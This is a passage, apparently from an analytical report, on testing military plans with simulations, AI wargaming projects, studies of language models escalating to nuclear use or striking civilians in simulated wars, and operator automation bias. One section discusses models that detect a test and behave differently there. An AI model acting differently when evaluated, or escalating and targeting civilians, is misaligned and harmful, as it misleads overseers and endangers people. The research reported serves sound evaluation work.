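The staff can learn more by giving both runs in each pair the same weather, enemy route and random events, and changing only the delay. At least 90 of the 180 runs in which the plan succeeded with a working link must then fail when the delay is added. An officer can compare a sample of these pairs to find where the two runs diverge. In most of the delayed runs, the order might reach the battery after the first enemy vehicles have crossed. The 20 runs that failed with a working link are also worth checking. If the enemy crossed somewhere else in 14 of them, the plan has a second weakness unrelated to radios.

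To deal with the delay, the staff might let the battery fire without an order if it sees bridging equipment in the water and headquarters has not answered within three minutes. In simulations with delays, the new plan succeeds in 160 of 200 runs. But in six of those 160 runs, the battery shells the brigade's own patrol as it returns by boat. These runs still count as successes because the definition of success covers only enemy vehicles. The staff need to include harm to friendly troops and civilians in the definition, change the firing rule and start again.

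Changing one assumption at a time can miss dangers that appear only in combination. The plan might survive cloud because a patrol can report by radio, and a broken radio because the drone can see, but fail when both happen. With ten assumptions and two settings for each, testing the original plan and each single change takes 11 versions, or 2,200 runs if each version is run 200 times. Testing every pair of changes adds 45 versions and 9,000 runs. Testing every combination takes 1,024 versions and more than 200,000 runs. A computer may manage that, but people cannot read that many results. A sensible staff therefore tests the single changes first, then the pairs that could plausibly occur together, such as jamming and an attack on headquarters.

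Simulations don't help if senior officers discard results they dislike. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers tested their plan in a wargame, and the officials running it rejected inconvenient outcomes twice. Japan then lost four aircraft carriers in the battle. The wargame had given the planners a reason to ask what they would do if American carriers turned up early, even though it could not have predicted the losses. A commander can guard against such dismissals by requiring anyone who overrules a result to give a written reason, and by having someone outside the planning team read it.

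### Thunderforge, GenWar and the large American wargames

The US military is adding AI to its planning and wargames through several projects, the best known of which is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI had won the contract for a prototype, which would also use Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first. Thunderforge was intended to support planning and decisions, automate workflows, draft orders and automatically wargame courses of action.

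Three months later, Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes an official who called it the command's first use of online AI tools for this purpose. These reports describe intentions and contain no information on whether planners using the tools caught more mistakes.

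In early experiments at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland that works for the US government, a language model took over part of an analyst's job. An analyst normally writes down how forces should behave, codes this into AFSIM, studies the output and tries again. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a test scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a person or a language model. The team had a new military scenario running in less than two weeks and thought that a cycle of planning and play could shrink from months to a few days.

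That work led to the GenWar Lab, which Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced in October 2025. Its dedicated facility is expected to open in 2026. One part, GenWar TTX, runs tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a crisis while AI agents play their advisers or enemy leaders. Its lead said users could run hundreds of wargames in days and look for patterns. Another part, GenWar Sim, lets players describe a move in ordinary language, which the software turns into instructions for AFSIM. A third, GenWar X, is for testing newer ideas, such as AI personas for particular adversaries. NextGenDefense reports that the laboratory is adapting its tools to run on classified networks, where they could use secret data about those adversaries.

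Connecting a language model to AFSIM is promising because the simulation's physics limits what the model can make up. If the model orders a tank to cross a river in ten seconds, the simulated tank will not arrive in that time. However, translating ordinary language into simulation orders can introduce new errors. If a player types "hold the bridge until dusk" and the software enters the wrong bridge or the wrong hour, the simulation tests the wrong plan. The player should see the translated order on a map and confirm it before the simulation starts.

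*Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026) describes a two-week Air Force wargame that ended in March 2026 and had more than 150 participants. It was the first operational use of WarMatrix, a system that links data and models, uses AI to speed up analysis, and records decisions and the evidence behind them. That record may be its most useful feature for finding errors, because analysts can go back and see what a player knew when making a bad decision.

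The Naval War College's Global 21 was larger still, with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk explain in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that simulation tools helped umpires decide whether forces had found and tracked certain ships. Analysts fed game data into an AI system to look for important findings, which they compared with their own. The new tools required more computers, specialists, staff and space. AI tools can have difficulty identifying which player's decision mattered in a complicated battle, so analysts still have to read the record themselves.

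Compton and colleagues also warn that designers can start to fit a game to its technology. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to build each turn around that hour. This would spoil a test of an overloaded team, because players who can rest while the computer works are not under the pressure they would face in war.

These organisations have mostly measured or forecast gains in speed. None of their accounts says how many mistakes planners fixed after a simulation exposed them. The Air Force's DASH trials at least compared the share of valid options produced with and without software. A wargaming programme could make a similar comparison by hiding, say, 20 known flaws in a set of plans and giving the plans to two groups of planners, only one of which has the AI tools. The programme should count both the flaws each group finds and the false alarms, since a tool that flags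 everything would find all 20 flaws.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Wargames that use language models as leaders are informative only if the models behave enough like leaders. Researchers began to examine this closely in 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), models ran eight invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), most of these models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

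In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against one another in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two models led invented nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

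The models picked actions from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the computer would replace it with something one to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw the replacement but was not told it was accidental.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a country, occurred in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves with a visible response, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

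Deadlines changed the results a good deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with deadlines, winning two of six games after winning all six without them. In one game Claude was close to total victory with one turn left, and in its reasoning it treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the change.

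Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, apparently in only two of the games. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but according to Payne's main text it had chosen lower steps, which the accident rule raised to all-out war. In some footnotes, Payne writes instead that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. If the main text is right, Payne's table of how far each model escalated counts accidents together with choices, and the table's other figures may too.

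### How much the rules of the game explain

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that offered a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore usually lose territory. Some scenarios also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders' profiles described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. People playing under these rules might have escalated as well.

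The rules cannot fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. The games are therefore better evidence of differences between models than of a general tendency to use nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of crises.

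War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. AI models played two nuclear-armed neighbours with an old border dispute. They avoided war at first, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers then gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they could not tell which difference mattered. The article contrasts its explanation with that of researchers Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy.

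Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates of nuclear use when they asked models single questions. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would contain at least one nuclear strike. The rest probably comes from differences in models and rules, and from how the sides react to each other over a long game. A headquarters that tests a planning tool with single questions could therefore miss behaviour that appears only after ten rounds of moves and replies.

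### Attacks on civilians in a simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines which targets models choose, rather than how far they escalate. The study ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each conflict, a single model controlled all six invented nations for 14 turns, and each nation could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

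| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per conflict | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Conflicts with at least one such strike | About two thirds | About one third | About one sixth |
| Dual-use targets struck per conflict | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so even one such strike is a serious fault in a tool that proposes targets. However, the models did not choose at random. Six nations each taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices per conflict. Random choices from the list of actions would produce about 42 attacks on civilian targets, 12 times as many as LLaMA-3.1 chose.

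The models chose more harmful strikes as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, the average from three real attacks. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These numbers can be used to compare models but are too rough to estimate deaths in a real war. Changing the model made more difference than moving the conflict between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

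Drinkall notes that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged violence. The study also has no human players for comparison, and its models are now old. The rise in harm over time is the finding most likely to last, because it appeared in all three models. A military buyer could easily check whether harm also rises over time with a newer model.

### Whether language models can stand in for people

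To find out whether models are more aggressive than people, researchers have to give both the same game. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did this with national-security experts, using a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their behaviour with the framing of the scenario, and could not portray meaningful differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, saying that models can be more aggressive.

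The models' weakness in portraying different opponents may matter more than their extra aggression. Analysts could allow for a model's aggression if they knew it was always a little too high. But a wargame is supposed to show how a cautious enemy general and a reckless one would respond to the same move. If a model plays both much the same way, even hundreds of games will vary very little, and planners may prepare for only one kind of enemy.

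Later models may be better at this. Payne's three models behaved so differently that opponents could learn how each tended to act, but this does not show that one model can play many characters. Jensen and colleagues found that models referred to countries' real policies. When models advised China, for example, a quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. However, knowing a policy does not mean a model can predict what leaders would do with their capital under attack.

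People in wargames are not a perfect standard either. They know nobody will die, and according to War on the Rocks, games push players to act more than real life does. Drinkall cites Emery's (2021) hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation because they hide the moral consequences from players. A language model also faces an extreme abstraction when it reads "strike: residential city" on a list.

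For now, it makes sense to use language models for the parts of a war game where realism matters least or is easy to check. A model can write routine reports from a neighbouring battalion, help umpires with paperwork, or suggest 50 things an enemy might try so that officers who know the enemy can pick the five most dangerous. But if the game is meant to test whether a staff can cope, the staff have to play themselves. A model playing the operations officer can answer 60 messages an hour, so the game would not show that a human in that job would be overloaded.

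### Small changes in wording

Jensen and colleagues tested changes to a question that ought to change the answer and changes that ought not to. A leader with one day left reasonably behaves differently from one with a month, but reordering the options or asking the same question again should make no difference.

Every question was asked five times, with the options shuffled each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use at least once and something milder at least once. A planner who asked one of those questions only once would not have known that the model might give the other kind of advice if asked again.

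The researchers also added two sentences to some questions, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and the other mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 points for GPT and 4.1 points for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Changing the country had a larger effect. Across all the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, and the study had no correct answers to compare the models' choices with.

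The language a model reasons in can also affect its recommendations. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. An allied headquarters that translates its scenarios may therefore find that the same model behaves somewhat differently.

A fixed list of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 19 per cent of answers about crises and 39 per cent of the others. The alternatives they gave often combined options or attached conditions, such as offering talks while keeping up pressure. For most of these alternatives, at least one of two experts judged that the closest listed option was the one the model usually chose, so the lists had not greatly misrepresented the models' preferences. But a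 planner would want a simulation to include a negotiated way out, so leaving it off the list is a serious omission.

Before relying on a simulation's result, staff can word the same scenario in three or four ways and run each version. If the brigade's plan fails under one wording and succeeds under the others, staff have learned something about the model but little about whether the plan would work.

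### Errors that every run shares

Repeating a simulation averages out luck but does not remove an error present in every run. War on the Rocks compares such an error to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak 100 times gives a very precise figure that is still too high.

Suppose a model playing the enemy attacks in 60 per cent of runs, but the real commander would attack only half the time. Increasing the number of runs from 200 to 20,000 would reduce the margin of error from about 7 points either way to under 1, but the estimate would still be about 10 points too high. The larger experiment may do more harm, because its narrow margin looks like strong evidence.

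The problem grows when the same model plays several parts. In Drinkall's simulations, one model ran all six nations. If the brigade uses one model to write its plan and to play the enemy, the simulated enemy may miss the same gaps that the model left in the plan. Using models from different companies helps somewhat. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models on the crisis questions, but none on questions about whether a country should build nuclear weapons, where almost every answer was no. When all eight models agree, they might be right, or they might have learned the same thing from similar texts.

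A consistent answer is not necessarily a good one. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent. Analysts can find an error that a model always makes only by comparing its answers with an outside source, such as a game with human players, the record of a past battle that the model has not seen, or the judgement of officers who have studied the enemy for years.

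### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it can detect that a scenario is not real. A scenario with an invented country called State Alpha and a menu of 30 actions looks very different from a headquarters' message traffic. A model that detects this might become more cautious, because training has rewarded careful answers in tests, or more reckless, because the story reads like a game it is supposed to win. Either way, its choices in the simulation would be a poor guide to its advice in a real crisis.

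Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test by running the same problem twice, once as an obvious exercise and once with realistic messages, including typing errors, irrelevant reports and slightly inconsistent times. A large difference in the results would be a warning. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, although a model may respond to the clues without mentioning them. Removing every clue is probably impossible, because the model will have been trained on many wargames and exam questions.

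This problem also arises in a milder form with people, who always know they are in an exercise. Armies therefore occasionally test staff without notice during normal work. They could test a planning tool in the same way by feeding it copies of real, routine traffic with one fact changed and keeping its answers away from the people giving orders.

### Finding a weakness without forecasting a war

A simulation that nobody trusts to predict events can still help find weaknesses, because staff can check those by other means. When the brigade's simulation shows orders reaching the battery too late, a signals officer can send 50 test messages across the real hills and time them. If they all arrive within a minute, even with friendly troops jamming the frequency, the staff can worry less about the link. They have no comparable way to test a simulation that shows the enemy giving up after the first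 salvo.

Very little evidence can also be enough to reveal a problem. If a tool proposes bombing a hospital once in 30 simulated conflicts, its buyers have good reason to add a block on protected sites, even if the rate in a real war would be different. Payne's games also give buyers reason to ask any planning tool for advice with and without a deadline and compare the answers, whether or not GPT-5.2 behaves like a real president.

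A plan that succeeds in every simulation may still fail, because it has been tested only against the dangers that someone put into the simulation. Even 200 successes in 200 runs would not rule out rare failures. Probasco and colleagues add that some uncertainty cannot be removed, just as no amount of data will settle an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. A commander who is told that a plan worked in every simulation should ask which assumptions the staff changed and which they left alone.

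Looking for weaknesses can also cause problems. A simulation can produce false ones, and a staff that fixes every one may end up with a plan too complicated to carry out at night in the rain. The plan can also become too closely fitted to the simulator. After 20 rounds of changes, the brigade may have found timing that beats the simulated enemy but might not beat a real one. To guard against this, the staff can have people outside the planning team write some scenarios at the start, and run them only when the plan is finished. If the plan succeeds in 170 of 200 runs of the familiar scenarios but only 110 of 200 runs of the new ones, the changes have probably fitted the plan to the simulator more than they have improved it for the real crossing.

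## Preparing operators to judge a machine's advice

The brigade can simulate its night operation hundreds of times in advance, but during the operation itself an analyst may have ten seconds to decide whether to believe a label on a screen. How well the analyst judges the label depends on training, the design of the screen and how often the software has been right before.

### Following, missing and rejecting advice

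Suppose software labels the six vehicles across the river as bridging equipment when they are farm lorries. If an analyst accepts the label and the battery shells the lorries, the analyst has made what psychologists call an error of commission. On another night the vehicles do carry bridging equipment, but cloud hides them and the software raises no alert. An analyst who has stopped watching the film and relies on the software misses the crossing, which is an error of omission. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may also have made an error of omission. Both kinds of error are forms of automation bias. An analyst shows algorithm aversion by dismissing a correct label after three false alarms that week.

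Some of these errors are much easier to find afterwards than others. After a bad strike, investigators can compare the recommendation in the log with what the battery hit. A missed crossing may leave nothing in the log. When an analyst rejects good advice, the log records the refusal, but often nobody checks what the vehicles were. A headquarters that investigates only bad strikes may therefore conclude that its people trust software too much, even if they reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

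Fear of blame may also make officers reluctant to overrule a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action with the same result. An officer can blame the software after letting a bad recommendation stand, but not after overruling a good one.

### Why accurate software weakens checking

People tend to check software less when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

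One reason may be the time it takes to find a mistake. Suppose an analyst needs three minutes to check a label. If the software is wrong one time in five, the analyst will find a mistake every 15 minutes on average. If it is wrong one time in 200, finding a mistake will take an average of ten hours. Few people can check carefully for that long, and a commander short of staff will want the analyst to do other work.

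Analysts can cancel out the benefit of better software if they stop checking its output. Suppose a program mislabels 10 vehicles in every 100 and analysts catch eight of the mistakes, so two get through. A better program mislabels only two, but if the analysts have stopped checking, both mistakes get through. The brigade has saved time, which may be worth having, but its targeting is no more accurate.

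Trust can also carry over from one tool to another. CSET describes a study in which drivers who started with more capable automation went on to trust other, potentially less capable, systems. An officer who moves from a headquarters with a good targeting tool to one with a poor tool may therefore need retraining, even if the screens look alike. Knowing a product well does not always prevent overreliance. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that he had driven past exits while using the company's Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails or calls.

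### The experiment at West Point

To measure these errors among future officers, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had some university education. The public group had taken the same test in 2022 as part of Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

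Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer. In harder rounds, the researchers might hide one of the features completely.

After each first answer, most participants saw advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomised the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

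The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

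The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. For the adjusted figures, the researchers used only 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, and allowed for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Leaving out the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the percentages. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

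The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Someone whose first answer was already correct had no reason to change it, but apparently still counted as rejecting the advice. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, they "rejected" it in 229 of about 258, or nearly nine times in ten. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of these rounds they probably agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The similar rejection rates for cadets and the public are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to good advice.

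Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. For the public, the description made little difference (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Taking account of testing is a good habit, but in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were wrong about equally often. A misleading description could therefore have more effect on an officer who takes testing into account than on one who ignores it.

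### What might explain the cadets' results

The cadets may have done better partly because they were better at identifying aircraft. The public identified 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

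West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may have helped. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it was more accurate than people. In the adjusted analysis, however, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in more than training, since all the cadets attended one American academy and the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

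The three years between the surveys also matter because chatbots became widespread in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The second point is less convincing for people under 25, who have taken up AI faster than most. To find out whether training caused the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign some cadets to training and test all the cadets at the same time.

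The experiment also provides little evidence about serving commanders, who are older and more experienced, and may have someone's life depending on their answer. It did not test missed alerts, because participants could change an answer only after seeing advice. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, the results do not show how cadets would behave after a month with a tool that was right 99 times in 100.

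In Horowitz and Kahn's full survey, people with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject an AI's advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore make some wary operators overconfident, but the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

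### Army and Navy habits with similar machines

CSET's comparison of the US Army's Patriot batteries with the Navy's Aegis warships shows how an organisation can teach its operators to trust or distrust a machine. Both systems can track and classify aircraft and missiles and, in some modes, fire without further human action, but the two services used these functions very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training relied too much on rote drills. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and the British Tornado. In a third friendly-fire incident, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile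 system.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, according to Breaking Defense. The Army had already introduced new measures to put people firmly in control when the battery hit the F/A-18, but requiring a person to make the decision could not give that person the knowledge to make it well.

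Better training alone might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. Brookings judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause it, although other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. Training would probably have helped more before the engagement than during it. A crew that understood how rare missile attacks had become, and how many friendly aircraft were overhead, might have asked to leave the automatic mode days earlier.

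The Navy gave its people more of the work. Several qualified sailors helped identify each aircraft, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. But it also told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had not received the correct reply. A crew could therefore distrust its equipment and still shoot too readily. People can also misread accurate data, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988.

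A similar weakness appeared in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for Houthi missiles and fired at them. The ship destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed distraction and a false belief that two systems were working. These were Link 16, a network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, and Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which queries aircraft by radio. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know IFF was down.

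This resembles an error of omission, because nothing prompted the sailors to doubt what their screens showed. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

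A handful of shootdowns in such different conditions cannot show which service's approach is safer. But the Gettysburg case suggests that putting people in charge of identifying aircraft helps much less if they do not know which instruments have failed.

### The touch screens on the USS John S. McCain

Operators can also misunderstand what a machine is doing, even when it offers no advice. The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain shows that a modernised control panel can cause this confusion. About a year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with a touch-screen system meant to let fewer sailors run the bridge.

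The new system gave frequent false alarms. In a reconstruction for ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues report that it issued 63 alerts in August 2017. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust its automated functions and often ran it in backup manual mode. Normally, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering between them, but in backup mode one station could take control by itself. Sanchez's distrust was understandable, but using backup mode removed a safeguard, and the Navy had not clearly explained the risk.

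On 21 August, in the crowded Singapore Strait, Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed. He told another sailor to take over the speed at the next console. During the change, someone accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he called out that he had lost steering. The steering worked throughout, but the next console now controlled it. Both screens showed which station was in control, in small green text.

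The sailor at the next console then slowed the ship. He believed he had linked the two propellers, but only the left one slowed, which pulled the ship further to the left. The tanker hit the ship three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

The crew could have restored control by pressing an emergency override button, which would probably have prevented the collision, according to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings listed by PassageMaker. But nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had proper training in using the console during a steering emergency, according to the U.S. Navy. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and speed in backup mode. The chief petty officer responsible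 for training the others had received less than an hour of instruction.

The remedies covered training and equipment. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) recommended that crews use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and that sailors prove they can transfer control between stations. The Navy also decided to bring back physical throttles. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis calls the touch-screen design "overly complex" and says that throttles were the most common request in a survey of the fleet. Task & Purpose explains that throttles give immediate feedback by touch and make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. The survey shows what sailors preferred, which is weaker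 evidence than a measured fall in mistakes.

There is a wider argument about whether to concentrate on training or design. Endsley (2019), testifying to Congress for a society of human-factors specialists, warned against relying too much on training and against blaming pilots for errors that better design would prevent. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military puts a system into service.

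The McCain case supports much of this, since the Navy needed years to refit its destroyers. But a captain can order a crew not to use backup mode the day someone discovers the danger. Crews need training even on a better panel. DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* describes sailors from the USS Fitzgerald practising on the new controls in May 2023, before technicians installed them on the ship.

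### Judging first and seeing the advice second

One way to keep people checking is to hide the software's answer until they have given their own. For example, the brigade's analyst watches the film, records "farm lorries, fairly sure", and only then sees the software's label, "bridging equipment". The disagreement prompts a second look. If the label had appeared first, the analyst might have looked only for evidence that supported it.

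Every participant in the West Point experiment worked in this order, so the study cannot show whether it is better than seeing the advice first. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question software's output and verify it independently. The review is the strongest research support for any of the practical measures here, although it was not specifically about military staff.

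This takes time, and an analyst cannot watch every hour of film before the software sorts it. The brigade could require a separate judgement for actions that it cannot reverse, and hide a random tenth of the labels for everything else. If there were 300 labels a day and each hidden one took two minutes to judge, the hidden labels would take an hour a day. Once the brigade had established what the vehicles really were, it could also count how often each analyst followed wrong labels and rejected correct ones.

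When the label appears, it should come with its source and the software's uncertainty. A useful screen might put the picture beside the label and add "film from 14:05, 70 per cent sure, left side hidden". Cadets in the West Point experiment took notice when told how well a tool had been tested. This offers some support for giving trained people that information, but the results do not show that it made anyone more accurate. The percentage also has to match how often the software is right, so about 70 of every 100 labels marked 70 per cent should be correct.

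Longer explanations may do harm. Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In experiments, clinicians given biased AI advice made less accurate diagnoses than they did without AI, even when the advice came with explanations. A few facts that an officer can check are probably more useful than a persuasive paragraph. The screen should also show in large letters when a sensor has failed, and display who has control as prominently as the ship's speed.

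### Drills with wrong advice and with none

Operators rarely see a good tool make a mistake in an ordinary exercise. If the software gets one label in 200 wrong, a drill with 50 labels has only about a 22 per cent chance of including an error. An instructor can plant five wrong labels, and remove the alerts for two real vehicles to test whether operators are still watching the footage.

The scoring also has to count the correct advice that operators reject. Otherwise, an officer who rejects all 50 labels would get full marks for catching the five wrong ones, despite also rejecting 45 correct ones. Instructors should also tell operators how accurate the tool is in normal use, or a drill with one wrong label in ten may teach them to distrust software that is wrong once in 200.

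Lyell and Coiera found that people checked a machine's advice better when its accuracy varied, which is indirect experimental evidence for planting errors in drills. It does not show that a drill will keep analysts alert months later. An army could find out by giving half of its analysts drills with planted errors and the rest ordinary drills, then testing everyone after three months.

Staff also need practice without the tool. CSET describes how, in 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew, who rarely had to handle such a situation, stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Some people later worried that automation had eroded pilots' skills. The McCain's helmsman could remember splitting the controls only once or twice before the night of the collision. These accident findings give good reasons to rehearse, but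 they don't measure how much rehearsal helps.

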